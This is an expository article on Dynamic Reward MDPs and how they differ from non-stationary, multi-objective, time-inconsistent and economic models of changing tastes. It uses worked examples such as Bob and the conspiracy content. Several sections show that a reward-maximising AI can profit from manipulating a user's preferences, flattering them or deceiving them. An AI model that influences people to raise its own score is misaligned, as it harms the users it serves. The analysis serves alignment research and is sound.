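# Reward as a changeable state: how it differs from non-stationary, multi-objective and time-inconsistent decision models

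## What is a decision process in which the reward function can change?

A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen in a decision problem, high for what someone wants and low for what they want to avoid. Researchers who design AI systems to serve people usually give the person one reward function, treat it as constant, and train the system to earn as much reward under it as possible. But people change their minds, partly because of the software they use every day. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model of this, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), in which the person's reward function can change during the interaction and the AI's own actions can change it.

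### The ordinary model

The DR-MDP extends the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s. MDPs are now the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. An MDP has four parts, ⟨S, A, T, R⟩. S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions the agent can take. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step.

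*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, illustrates this with a robot that collects empty cans. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. Searching on a low battery risks that penalty, and the designer can solve the MDP to find out whether the risk is worth taking.

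Four more terms come up constantly:

- A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s.
- The horizon, H, is the number of steps over which rewards count. It can be infinite.
- The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value.
- An optimal policy, π*, maximises the expected total E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})], where t runs from 0 to H−1.

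With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now. Carroll and colleagues use a finite horizon and no discounting (γ = 1), so their total is the plain sum of the rewards.

"Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. If a fall has bent the robot's arm, the state must include the bend.

In an ordinary MDP with an infinite horizon and discounted rewards, at least one policy is best from every starting state at once (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). People may disagree about what R should be, but once they have settled it, there is an answer to what the agent should do, and finding it is a matter of computation.

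The agent cannot change the reward function itself. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, and they always include the computation of reward there because it defines the task. The robot may know exactly how its cans are counted, but it cannot change how the counting is done.

When the task is to serve a person, nobody can simply write down the reward function R, so researchers try to learn it from what the person does (inverse reinforcement learning) or from the person's judgements of the system's outputs (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF). Recent work still mostly assumes that one fixed function underlies the data. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a film recommender whose user is still finding out which films they like. The user's choices change from week to week as they learn about their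 own reward function, but the function the recommender has to infer stays the same. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) also treats people's comparisons as generated from a single ground-truth reward.

Psychological evidence, much of it collected in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), fits that assumption poorly. Hunger and arousal alter how impatient people are and how they weigh risks. People also come to value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. It is fair to ask whether a hungry shopper's preferences have changed or only their physical state, and the DR-MDP formalism handles this question in an unusual way.

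### Putting the person into the model

Carroll and colleagues define a DR-MDP as a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S and A are as before. Θ is a set of cognitive states, where each θ represents whatever in the person determines how they currently evaluate events. This can include preferences, beliefs and moods.

The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). A single draw from it gives both the next state of the world, s′, and the next state of the person, θ′. They are drawn together because each can depend on the other. For example, a news story changes a reader, who then clicks on different stories. The function also depends on the AI's action a, so a recommendation can change both what is on the screen and the person reading it.

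In place of the single R there is a family of reward functions, one R_θ for each θ. Every member of the family is complete. It puts a number on every possible step, including steps the person would live through in a quite different frame of mind. One event can therefore have several scores. In the paper's opening example Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The earlier Alice's reward function gives the order a low score and the later Alice's gives it a high one, though it is the same order, eaten on the same evening. Scoring a step lived under one cognitive state by the reward function of another is cross-evaluation, and an MDP with a single R, blind to cognitive states, leaves no room for it. (One can fold θ into the state and get an ordinary MDP back, but only after deciding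 which function scores each step.)

Combining beliefs and moods with preferences is a modeling choice. Kanwal and Tran instead give preferences and beliefs separate variables, θ_t and b_t, which evolve alongside the world state. They also separate the AI's action from the "interaction structure", which is how the product frames options and asks for input. Designers and institutions control this structure. Separating beliefs from preferences makes it possible to distinguish a user who has learned something from one whose values have shifted, but the system then has to infer a second hidden quantity from clicks and conversation.

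### What counts as the person's reward function

Carroll and colleagues deliberately define R_θ in practical terms, as the output of the best available reward-learning technique when it is used on a person in cognitive state θ to learn how they would now evaluate every possible step. If the technique is used again on the same person much later (they suggest 80 years), the output will almost certainly differ, and that difference counts as a change of reward function.

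The paper questions whether people have a "true" reward function, and argues that it would be out of reach even if it existed. One way to find it would be for the learning technique to infer what a person really wants despite their biases and inconsistencies. That requires a correct model of human error, and the usual model is plainly wrong. It assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones and make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. A technique that overestimates people's competence may infer from a weak chess player's moves that the player wants to lose. Earlier work has also shown that it is impossible in general to learn the biases from the data along with the reward function.

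The other way is to put the person in a condition where their feedback is free of error, though no actual user will ever be in that condition. Philosophers have described a person like this as an ideal observer, who is fully informed, impartial and calm. Firth's 1952 version is omniscient.

So developers have to work with learned reward functions that appear to change, and the authors model these. They take no position on which changes are "real", though they are inclined to think that neither having just eaten breakfast nor correcting a false belief should count as a change of reward function. But to exclude such things, a learning technique would have to separate them from preferences in the feedback, and current techniques mostly don't. Even with a clean separation, designers would have to make value judgements. For example, a designer who models beliefs separately would have to decide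 whether to score each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. Under that rule, which may be sensible, the AI would gain nothing by deceiving the person.

This agnosticism makes "Bob's reward function changed" partly a statement about the measuring instrument, so two laboratories with different techniques could attribute different changes to the same user. A tutor who corrects a false belief and a swindler who plants one may also produce transitions of the same form. The argument for the definition is that an AI system optimises the reward function it has, which is the learned one. If flattery reliably raises the learned score, a system trained on that score has an incentive to flatter, whether or not the higher score reflects a change in the user's preferences.

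The paper also assumes that the whole family of reward functions, and the way people move between them, is known. It sketches a way to learn both by grouping people who share a cognitive state, fitting one reward function per group, and estimating the transitions from records of people over time. This assumes that different people can share a cognitive state and that someone can tell which state each person is in, and both assumptions look hard to satisfy. But full knowledge is the harder test for the argument that follows, because if it remains unclear what the AI should do even when every R_θ is known, better data will not settle the matter.

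### Bob and the conspiracy content

The smallest example in the paper concerns a user named Bob. The world has one state, so only Bob can change. He is either natural or influenced, and he starts out natural. At each step the AI either does nothing or shows him conspiracy content. Showing it makes him influenced at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to natural, whichever he was before. The two reward functions are these:

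| | AI does nothing | AI influences Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's reward function | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's reward function | −100 | +100 |

Each row shows the scores from one version of Bob's reward function, which may not be the one he has at that step. Natural Bob's function gives −100 to conspiracy content even when Bob has already become a conspiracy theorist, because natural Bob never wants to see it, whatever he might become. Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he were to recover. The values are meant to be plausible ratings that someone in each frame of mind would give if a researcher asked them to rate the AI's possible actions.

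Suppose the interaction lasts three steps. Each function's score depends only on the AI's action, so its total depends only on how many times the AI influences Bob.

| Times the AI influences Bob | Total by natural Bob's function | Total by influenced Bob's function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +30 | −300 |
| 1 | −80 | −100 |
| 2 | −190 | +100 |
| 3 | −300 | +300 |

The pattern holds for any number of steps. Over H steps with k acts of influence, the total reward is 10H − 110k under natural Bob's function and 200k − 100H under influenced Bob's. The first total falls with each act of influence and the second rises, so the only best policy is never to influence under natural Bob's function and always to influence under influenced Bob's. Randomised policies do not change this, because the same formulas give their expected totals when k is the expected number of acts.

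Carroll and colleagues call a policy optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected sum of R_θ over all the steps, using the same R_θ at every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ. A cognitive state θ is reachable if at least one policy gives it some chance of occurring. Bob's case is normatively ambiguous, so unlike in an ordinary MDP, knowing everything about the problem does not settle what the AI should do. The paper then compares eight objectives that would settle it.

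Reward functions can differ and change without any ambiguity. If influenced Bob's function gave +5 to doing nothing and +1 to influence, both that function and natural Bob's would favor leaving him alone. An ordinary MDP is a DR-MDP with only one θ, so it is never ambiguous. Whether a case is ambiguous also does not depend on whether influenced Bob's 100 points are worth as much as natural Bob's, because multiplying one row of the payoffs by a thousand does not change either function's best policy. Comparability matters only if someone adds the two Bobs' scores together, which is a contested step.

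Reachability depends on what the AI can do. Influenced Bob exists only if the AI shows Bob the conspiracy content, and his reward function is part of the comparison only because the AI could show him that content. If the content didn't change Bob's cognitive state, natural Bob's reward function would be the only reachable one, and the ambiguity would disappear.

Carroll and colleagues use a second story to test the intuition that natural Bob is obviously the one to listen to. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her be. When tired, she does not want nudges, but when energised, she wants to be nudged even at times when she is tired. The payoffs and transitions are numerically identical to Bob's, yet many readers who side with natural Bob will hesitate to side with tired Diana. If both reactions are right, no rule based only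 on those numbers can agree with both.

One can object that the model omits something important, perhaps how each change comes about, and should include it. The authors accept that their argument depends partly on such gaps, but reply that designers of real systems will never manage to elicit everything relevant. That seems right for a general-purpose assistant and less obvious for a narrow product such as a fitness app.

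The definition of normative ambiguity also ignores what caused the reward function to change. If Bob drifted into conspiracy thinking without any help from the AI, both of his reward functions would still be reachable, so the case would still count as ambiguous. But the cause matters a great deal when judging the AI. There are therefore two questions to ask about any model of changing or conflicting goals: where does the change come from, and whose reward function evaluates each step?

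These questions have different answers in four older kinds of model. A non-stationary MDP lets rewards or transition probabilities vary with time. The finite-horizon model of Chi and colleagues, for example, has a separate reward function r_h for each step h, so Bob's tastes could change on a fixed schedule. In a time-inconsistent model, a person's best plan today stops being best later even though nothing unexpected has happened. Only exponential discounting (a constant γ per step) rules this out, according to a theorem restated in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024). A multi-objective model scores each step on several scales, all in force from the start, so the two Bobs' totals would be two entries in one list. A constrained model maximises one total within limits on something else. For example, it could maximise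 Bob's enjoyment from moment to moment, on condition that his reward function follows the path it would have taken without the AI.

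## If the reward function is just one more state variable, why is this not an ordinary MDP?

The state of an MDP can include anything that matters for the future. For example, the can-collecting robot's state includes its battery level, which its own actions drain, and the model is still an ordinary MDP. A sceptic can treat Bob the same way, by combining his cognitive state θ with the state of the world s into ṡ = (s, θ) and using one fixed reward function R(ṡ, a, ṡ′) whose scores depend on θ. The result is a factored MDP, meaning an MDP whose state is a list of separate variables, and standard algorithms can solve it. If this works, the DR-MDP is not a new kind of model.

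Carroll and colleagues argue in an appendix that a single fixed reward function R cannot hold all the judgements in the DR-MDP. Bob has two frames of mind and the AI has two actions, so R needs four numbers. When Bob is already influenced and the AI shows him conspiracy content, influenced Bob's reward function gives the step +100 and natural Bob's gives it −100, but R can hold only one number for that step. Across the four cases, the DR-MDP contains eight judgements, and the factored MDP can keep only four.

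Most people would score each step by the reward function Bob has at that step, which gives the real-time reward objective, Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). But his reward function can change during a step. When the AI first shows him the content, he starts the step with his natural reward function and ends it with the influenced one, and the definition of a factored MDP gives no reason to prefer the first. If we scored the step with the influenced one, the first act of influence would earn +100 while doing nothing would earn +10, so the AI should influence him even if the interaction lasts a single step.

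### Bob under the real-time objective

The usual choice is to score each step with the reward function Bob has when the step begins. The AI then earns 10 at every step if it always leaves him alone, for a total of 10H over H steps. If it always influences him, it earns −100 at the first step, when Bob is still natural, and +100 at each later step, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1).

| Number of steps, H | Never influence | Always influence |
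|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Always influencing Bob gives the highest total when 90H > 200, which means when there are at least three steps. Mixed plans do worse because starting late gives up some of the steps worth 100, and stopping loses 100 because influenced Bob hates being left alone. Carroll and colleagues describe the best policy as influencing Bob whatever frame of mind he is in. Strictly, it would be better to leave him alone if he were natural with two steps or fewer to go, but the policy never brings him to that point. Natural Bob's reward function counts only at the first step, so his objection enters the sum once.

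Carroll and colleagues point out that defending this result requires two assumptions that philosophers and economists dispute: that a person's good over time is the sum of the good at each moment, and that scores given by different selves are on a common scale. A defender who accepts both can argue that, if the numbers are right, Bob gets far more out of life as a conspiracy theorist, and that objecting to this is just prejudice against his later self. The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If influenced Bob's scores are divided by ten, always influencing him earns 10H − 110, which is less than 10H at every horizon, so the AI should never influence him. Yet this rescaling doesn't change which policy either Bob thinks is best.

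A score worse than −100 would not settle the matter, though the defender might argue that natural Bob should have given one if he minded so much. To protect himself over ten steps, he would have to rate the first act of influence below −800, and over a hundred steps, below −8,900. But he would then be setting his scores in response to influenced Bob's, and influenced Bob could raise his own in return, with no end to the escalation. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

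They also point out that the real-time objective can conflict with a policy that all of the person's reward functions support. Suppose natural Bob gives 10 to being left alone and 9 to influence, while influenced Bob gives 100 and 99, with the same transitions as before. Never influencing him scores highest under both functions, so the case isn't normatively ambiguous. But over three steps the real-time total for leaving him alone is 30, and the total for influencing him twice and then stopping is 9 + 99 + 100 = 208. The AI changes Bob because influenced Bob gives every action a higher score. Being easier to please may benefit him, but that is a claim about welfare, and a programmer who adds θ to the state has made it without noticing.

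The sceptic can avoid this by refusing to say which Bob fills in the cells. But then the factored MDP has no reward function, so it doesn't determine an optimal policy, just as a DR-MDP doesn't until someone chooses an objective. Here Carroll and colleagues claim only that their notation is better. With R_θ, but not with a single R over (s, θ), a designer can write down how someone who is not being manipulated would judge a future in which they are happily manipulated. In this half of the reply, Carroll and colleagues concede that the sceptic is right once someone has chosen the objective.

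### Every objective gives an MDP

Carroll and colleagues prove that for any DR-MDP and any rule U(ξ) that gives each trajectory ξ one number, there is an ordinary MDP in which exactly the same policies are optimal. A trajectory is the full record of an interaction: every world state, cognitive state and action from start to finish. The proof builds the ordinary MDP in four steps.

1. Replace each state with the whole history up to that point, so that ṡ_t = (s_0, θ_0, a_0, …, s_t, θ_t).
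2. Let the transition function add the latest action and the new s and θ to the end of the history, with the same probabilities as before.
3. Set the reward to zero at every step except the last. The length of the history shows which step that is.
4. At the last step, pay out U(ξ) for the trajectory just completed.

Each trajectory now has the same probability and the same total reward in both models, so each policy has the same expected total reward in both, and the same policies are optimal.

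Bob's case over three steps has eight possible trajectories. The table lists the final payout for each under two choices of U, the real-time objective and the initial reward objective. The initial reward objective scores every step by the reward function the person had at the start, which here is natural Bob's.

| What the AI does | Real-time payout | Initial-reward payout |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, nothing, nothing | 30 | 30 |
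| nothing, nothing, influence | −80 | −80 |
| nothing, influence, nothing | −190 | −80 |
| nothing, influence, influence | 10 | −190 |
| influence, nothing, nothing | −190 | −80 |
| influence, nothing, influence | −300 | −190 |
| influence, influence, nothing | −100 | −190 |
| influence, influence, influence | 100 | −300 |

The two columns have the same histories and transitions but define different MDPs with opposite solutions. So the theorem provides an MDP for each objective but not for the DR-MDP itself, and the construction gives no basis for choosing between the columns.

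The construction also makes the state space much larger. Bob's original problem has two states. With histories as states, there are seven states in which the AI has to act over three steps, and more than a million over twenty. No history repeats within an interaction, so a system that learns by trial and error has little chance to reuse what it learned. For the real-time objective, however, adding the current θ to the state is enough, as the sceptic proposed. Carroll and colleagues leave open which other objectives need less than the full history.

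The theorem shows that changing reward functions create no new kind of optimisation problem. Any behaviour that an objective of this form rewards could also be rewarded in an ordinary MDP. But the proof works for any U and never uses the fact that θ has to do with reward. It would still hold if θ were the weather, so it can't show that preference change is unimportant.

The translation also loses information. If influenced Bob had the same reward function as natural Bob, there would be no normative ambiguity. Yet the MDP for the initial reward objective would not change, because it does not use influenced Bob's reward function. Someone who had only that MDP could not tell whether Bob's two selves agree or strongly disagree.

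### Can the numbers alone show which objective is right?

Translating a DR-MDP into an MDP requires an objective, and Carroll and colleagues argue that the DR-MDP's own structure may not determine which one to choose. In one of their examples, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired. The numbers are the same as in Bob's example, so the best policy under the real-time objective is to nudge her at every step, just as it is to influence Bob at every step. Yet Carroll and colleagues label this policy undesirable for Bob and hard to assess for Diana. One can argue that energised Diana speaks for her higher self, but also that a tired adult who wants to be left alone has a right to be.

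Suppose the right thing is to side with natural Bob and energised Diana, and one system starts at random in one of their two stories. Carroll and colleagues conclude that any objective will get at least one of the two wrong. Taken literally, that is too strong, because a trajectory records which states occurred, so a designer could write an objective that uses natural Bob's function in Bob's story and energised Diana's in Diana's. The conclusion does hold for general rules such as "use the function the person has now" or "use the one they started with", which pick the evaluator by its place in the sequence and so must treat the two stories alike. Carroll and colleagues accept that an ad hoc objective is easy to write for toy examples. They are worried about systems like a social media feed, where almost any choice of content pushes people towards or away from some hobby, holiday destination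 or political party, and nobody can go through the cases one by one.

A stronger objection is that a DR-MDP cannot score the change from one reward function to another. R_θ scores only the world state, the action and the next world state. Carroll and colleagues list this among the limits of their formalism. If people could rate such changes directly, tired Diana might give −100 to the nudge and +150 to becoming energised, while natural Bob would give a very low score to becoming a conspiracy theorist. The two stories would then have different numbers, and a general rule could treat them differently.

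Adding detail would help in many cases. But according to the paper, structurally similar situations will quite plausibly produce similar learned rewards, whatever people's intuitions about them, and even each self's true reward function might give matching numbers in two such stories, particularly if scores from different selves have no common scale. For example, while slumped on the couch, Diana may sincerely give a low score to becoming someone who wants to exercise, and then her numbers match Bob's again. So extra detail makes collisions rarer but can't guarantee that the remaining ones are harmless, and someone still has to decide whose rating of the change counts.

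### Economists and changing tastes

The idea that choices change tastes is much older than the DR-MDP. In the nineteenth century Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to grow. Day (1986), in *A note on endogenous preferences and adaptive economizing*, says Pareto saw the issue too, and dates the first concentrated work on it to Duesenberry and Modigliani in 1949. Economists call such tastes endogenous because they depend on what happens inside the model. The standard case is habit formation, where past consumption strengthens present desire.

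The most influential treatment makes exactly the sceptic's move. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains: they are there, they will be there next year, and they are the same for everyone. What changes, on their account, is how good people are at getting satisfaction out of things. A listener wants music appreciation, M, and produces it from the time t spent listening and a stock S of "consumption capital":

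M_j = M(t_j, S_j), with S_j = h(M_{j−1}, M_{j−2}, …, E_j),

where j is the period and E_j stands for education and other skills. Past listening adds to the stock, a bigger stock makes each hour more productive, and appreciation becomes cheaper to produce. The listener consumes more of it with the same tastes as before.

Heroin works the other way round. The user produces euphoria, but past euphoria reduces the stock, so each later unit of euphoria takes more heroin. If the user's demand for euphoria is insensitive to its price, heroin use rises while euphoria falls. Stigler and Becker conclude that a user who accurately foresees these effects and takes heroin anyway is better off than if someone had prevented it. They explain advertising similarly, as making households believe, correctly or not, that a product delivers more of what they already want, which has the same effect as a price cut.

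In this scheme, Bob builds up a stock by consuming conspiracy content, and the stock makes the same content give him more of something he has always wanted, perhaps the feeling of being in on a secret. Stigler and Becker assume that the consumer maximises a discounted sum of one unchanging utility function, and they remark in a footnote that stable preferences, applied consistently, imply a discount rate of zero. If the stock is treated as θ, their objective is the real-time objective. A rational Bob with three steps left would then choose to become a conspiracy theorist, by the same arithmetic as above.

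Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, developed the approach into the standard economic model of addiction. The blog summary *Becker, Grossman, and Murphy (1991) on Rational Addiction* (2015) gives the utility function of a later short paper by the same school as U(t) = u[c(t), S(t), y(t)], where c is the addictive good, S the stock of addictive capital and y everything else. There is one function u, and it always takes the current stock as its input. So the model can't represent how today's non-smoker judges the cigarettes they would smoke later as a smoker, except by predicting how much the smoker will enjoy them.

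This has consequences for policy. *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, a study published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that under the model, governments should regulate addictive goods only for the harm that users do to other people. The study also tests whether smokers look ahead, as the model predicts. Earlier evidence that they do proved fragile, but the study finds that cigarette consumption drops after a state enacts a tax rise and before the rise takes effect. This is good evidence that smokers look ahead, but not that the smoker's later enjoyment should outweigh the non-smoker's objection, because people who look ahead could accept or reject that judgment.

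Stigler and Becker admit that their claim has no direct proof, and they ask readers to judge it by how much behaviour it explains. Folding taste into the state loses little for that purpose, since a theory of what Bob will click on needs only the function that drives his behaviour at the time. An assistant that acts on Bob's behalf must instead decide whether his later clicks justify what it did to him, and a theory can fit those clicks without answering that question.

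### Voters whose preferences respond to decisions

The closest formal ancestor of the DR-MDP is the social choice MDP, which models the preferences of a group. *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (Parkes and Procaccia, 2013) motivates it with the example of MoveOn, an advocacy organisation that changes what its members care about next by campaigning for a cause. The state is the list of all members' current rankings of the alternatives, and the action is the alternative the organisation picks. Each member's ranking then changes at random, with probabilities that depend on the member's present ranking and on the pick. With n members and m alternatives there are (m!)^n states, so ten members and three causes give about 60 million. Much of the paper shows how to make the problem tractable by grouping members whose preferences change in the same way.

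The paper's model includes preferences in the state and lets actions change them, eleven years before the DR-MDP. But the reward belongs to the designer. In one example, the designer receives a reward of 1 whenever the organisation picks the designer's favourite cause. In another, the designer receives 1 for picking a Condorcet winner, an alternative that a majority of members currently prefers to each of the others. In both, the designer maximises the discounted sum of rewards. The second example has the same form as the real-time objective, because it evaluates each decision by the group's preferences at the time.

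Carroll and colleagues object that such a policy might begin with choices that every member dislikes, if those choices bring the members into agreement later. That is true of the unconstrained model, but Parkes and Procaccia saw that maximising reward could violate basic standards of fair voting, and most of their algorithms find the best policy that respects such a standard. One of these standards, Pareto optimality, rules out the case in the objection because it forbids picking an alternative when there is another that everyone prefers.

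A milder form of steering is still possible. Take three members who rank the causes x, y, z as x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y. Every cause is someone's favourite, so Pareto optimality allows all three. There is no Condorcet winner, so nothing the designer picks earns a reward yet. The best policy will pick whichever cause converts the members fastest, because consensus earns rewards from then on. The members' views of the causes don't affect that choice. The voting standards don't prevent this, because they depend only on members' preferences at the time of each decision, not on what today's members think of being converted.

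Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, give axioms under which the MDP's reward function agrees with utilitarianism, the rule of maximising the sum of people's utilities. Replacing the designer's reward with this one answers the complaint that the designer's favourite cause is arbitrary, but it does not by itself give today's members a say over decisions the group will make after its preferences have changed.

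### An older form of cross-evaluation

Every model so far has put taste in the state and used present taste to judge outcomes. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker took a different approach, first for two goods in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes* (1971) and then for any number of goods in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005). The 2005 paper starts from the question of how to measure welfare when the measuring rod changes along with what it measures.

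In the 2005 model, a person consumes a basket of goods x and has tastes q, which follow past consumption according to dq/dt = Qx − αq. The term Qx moves tastes towards what the person is consuming, and the term αq makes the influence of older consumption fade. If consumption stays constant, tastes settle. Utility is U(x; q), and von Weizsäcker denies that utilities under different values of q are comparable. Adding them up over time, as the real-time objective does, would therefore be meaningless.

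He allows a much more limited comparison. A moment counts as an improvement if, by the person's current tastes, their current basket is at least as good as those of the immediate past. The person's tastes were slightly different then, so this is cross-evaluation, and this kind of comparison predates the DR-MDP by decades. An improvement path is a chain of such moments with a definite gain at the end.

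Such a path might go in a circle, with the person feeling better off at every step but ending up where they began. Von Weizsäcker shows that, under certain conditions, this cannot happen if preferences are adaptive, meaning that getting used to something never makes a person like it less compared with the alternatives. Someone who would choose tea over coffee while used to coffee will still choose tea once used to it. Improvement paths then rank all baskets consistently, and a single function V(x) represents the ranking. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013), a later draft, makes the stronger claim that welfare economics with endogenous preferences is possible if and only if preferences are adaptive.

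Bob's preferences are adaptive in this sense, since each Bob favours what he is used to. Von Weizsäcker describes Bob's predicament, in which each of two situations looks better to the person adapted to it, and holds that comparing them directly isn't really feasible. His method would reject a sudden switch to conspiracy content, because it looks worse by the tastes Bob has when the switch comes. But if the content came in small doses, mixed with other things Bob enjoys, each step might count as an improvement by his tastes at the time, and the steps could lead to a situation natural Bob would have rejected.

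This rule uses only a small subset of the possible cross-evaluations. It uses present tastes to evaluate the recent past but never the future, which von Weizsäcker leaves out because it is open and uncertain. A DR-MDP specifies how every reachable reward function scores every possible step, including steps in a future that the person would now reject, and it leaves open which reward function to use for evaluation. The older models already let actions change tastes, but they did not include this complete set of scores.

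It is also the hardest part to estimate from real data. Purchases and clicks show what people want in their frame of mind at the time. To learn what they think of choices they would make in another frame of mind, someone has to ask them or observe them acting on that opinion, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse her future orders.

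## What do non-stationary models assume about where change comes from?

What people want from an assistant often changes for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as having a child, falling ill or losing a job. Reinforcement learning already has models of a world that changes on its own, and they seem to suit these cases.

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, write a non-stationary MDP as (S, A, T, r, p), where T is the number of steps, r is a list of reward functions r_1, …, r_T, and p is a list of transition functions p_1, …, p_T. The mean reward for action a in state s at step t is r_t(s, a), so the same action in the same state can have a different mean reward at a different step. The learner knows neither list in advance. Applications include bidding for advertising slots, ride-sharing and inventory control.

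If the lists could change without limit, past data would be useless. Cheung and colleagues therefore cap the total change with two variation budgets:

B_r = Σ_t max_{s,a} |r_{t+1}(s, a) − r_t(s, a)|

B_p = Σ_t max_{s,a} ‖p_{t+1}(· | s, a) − p_t(· | s, a)‖₁

B_r is the sum over time of the largest change in any reward between one step and the next. B_p is the same sum for the transition probabilities. As *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) points out, such a budget covers both slow and abrupt change. A reward that rises by 0.001 a thousand times uses as much of the budget as one that rises by 1 in a single step.

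The usual way to grade a learner is by its regret, meaning how much less it earned than the best policy would have. But in a changing world there may be no single best policy. An overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), therefore defines dynamic regret by comparing the learner with a sequence of policies, each of them optimal at its own moment. Cheung and colleagues use the version

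Σ_t (ρ*_t − E[r_t(s_t, a_t)]),

where ρ*_t is the best long-run average reward the learner could earn if the conditions of step t lasted forever. Low dynamic regret means that the learner has kept up with the changes.

### How a learner tracks drift

The simplest way to track changing rewards is to discard old observations. A sliding-window learner estimates rewards from only the last w observations. A longer window makes the estimates less noisy, but they may be out of date. For a simpler problem without states, *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) sets w in proportion to (T/B)^(2/3), where B is the variation budget. If the total change is eight times as large, the window should be a quarter as long.

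When the problem has states, forgetting old data leaves the learner with few recent visits to most of them. Its estimated model can then make short journeys between states look very long, up to about the length of the window. Cheung and colleagues correct this by making the learner more optimistic about transitions it has not tried lately. Their regret bound grows with (B_r + B_p)^(1/4) · T^(3/4), so regret per step shrinks towards zero as long as the total change grows more slowly than the number of steps. A second algorithm achieves the same bound without knowing the budgets.

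Another approach is to detect when the change happened. In *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) test whether the value of the best actions has stayed constant, find the most recent stretch of data over which it has, and train only on that stretch. They applied this to a study that sent American medical interns phone prompts to be more active. In some specialties, the resulting policy gained an average of about 100 steps a day per person.

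One reason given for expecting change in that study is that interns may get used to the prompts or tire of them. The prompts would cause this change, but the model represents it as r_t, a function of the date. That works while the prompts continue at roughly the same rate. An intern who received half as many prompts would presumably tire of them later, and the fitted r_t could not predict when.

### Change that the agent causes

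Cheung and colleagues state that their rewards and transitions vary "independently of the policy", which makes the change exogenous. Some other non-stationary models let the agent's actions affect the change. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, classifies models by their scope (which parts of the problem can change) and by what drives the change. Passive change does not depend on the agent's actions, active change does, and hybrid change combines the two. Some listed models, such as hidden-mode MDPs, allow only passive change. Others allow all three, including the mixed-observability MDP, which dates from 2010.

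*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy example of a robot to show what goes wrong when a learner mistakes active change for passive change. The robot has one task a day. Walking earns 8, and running earns 10 because it finishes sooner. But running wears out the motors, which slightly lowers the next day's return from both walking and running. Suppose each day of running lowers it by 5%.

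| Day | Running earns | Walking would earn | Total so far, always running | Total so far, always walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 45 | 40 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 80 | 80 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 128 | 160 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 157 | 240 |

The second and third columns describe a robot that has run every day so far. Each day, running returns a quarter more than walking. A method that assumes passive drift will attribute the falling returns to outside causes and keep choosing the better action for the day. The robot will therefore run every day, which makes the damage worse. If the robot has exactly 30 days, the best plan is to walk until five days are left and then run, for a total of 245.

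Dynamic regret compares the robot's choice each day with the best choice for the motors it has that day. Running is always the best choice by this measure, so the robot has zero regret even as it destroys itself. The measure makes sense when the sequence of environments is given, but here the robot's own choices produce the sequence.

Chandak and colleagues therefore let each decision process depend on what the agent did in the one before. The agent goes through a series of episodes M_1, M_2, and so on. Each is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP whose state the agent sees only in part, with its own transitions and its own reward function R_i. If H_i is the record of what happened in episode i, the next episode is m′ with probability

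Pr(M_{i+1} = m′ | M_i = m, H_i = h).

They acknowledge that one could join all the episodes into a single "mega" POMDP, much as one can fold θ into the state. Their practical objection is that standard methods for one endless episode assume the agent can always return to earlier states. In public health, for example, an agent cannot return to the conditions of a past year.

Instead they assume that performance changes according to a fixed rule, where how well a policy does in the next episode depends only on how well it does in this one and on which policy is used in between. Their algorithm first estimates how a policy would have performed in each past episode, then how that performance would have changed if the policy itself had been in use. The second step is necessary because the records of a robot that mostly ran show walking getting worse every day, even though walking would not have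 declined this way if the robot had only walked.

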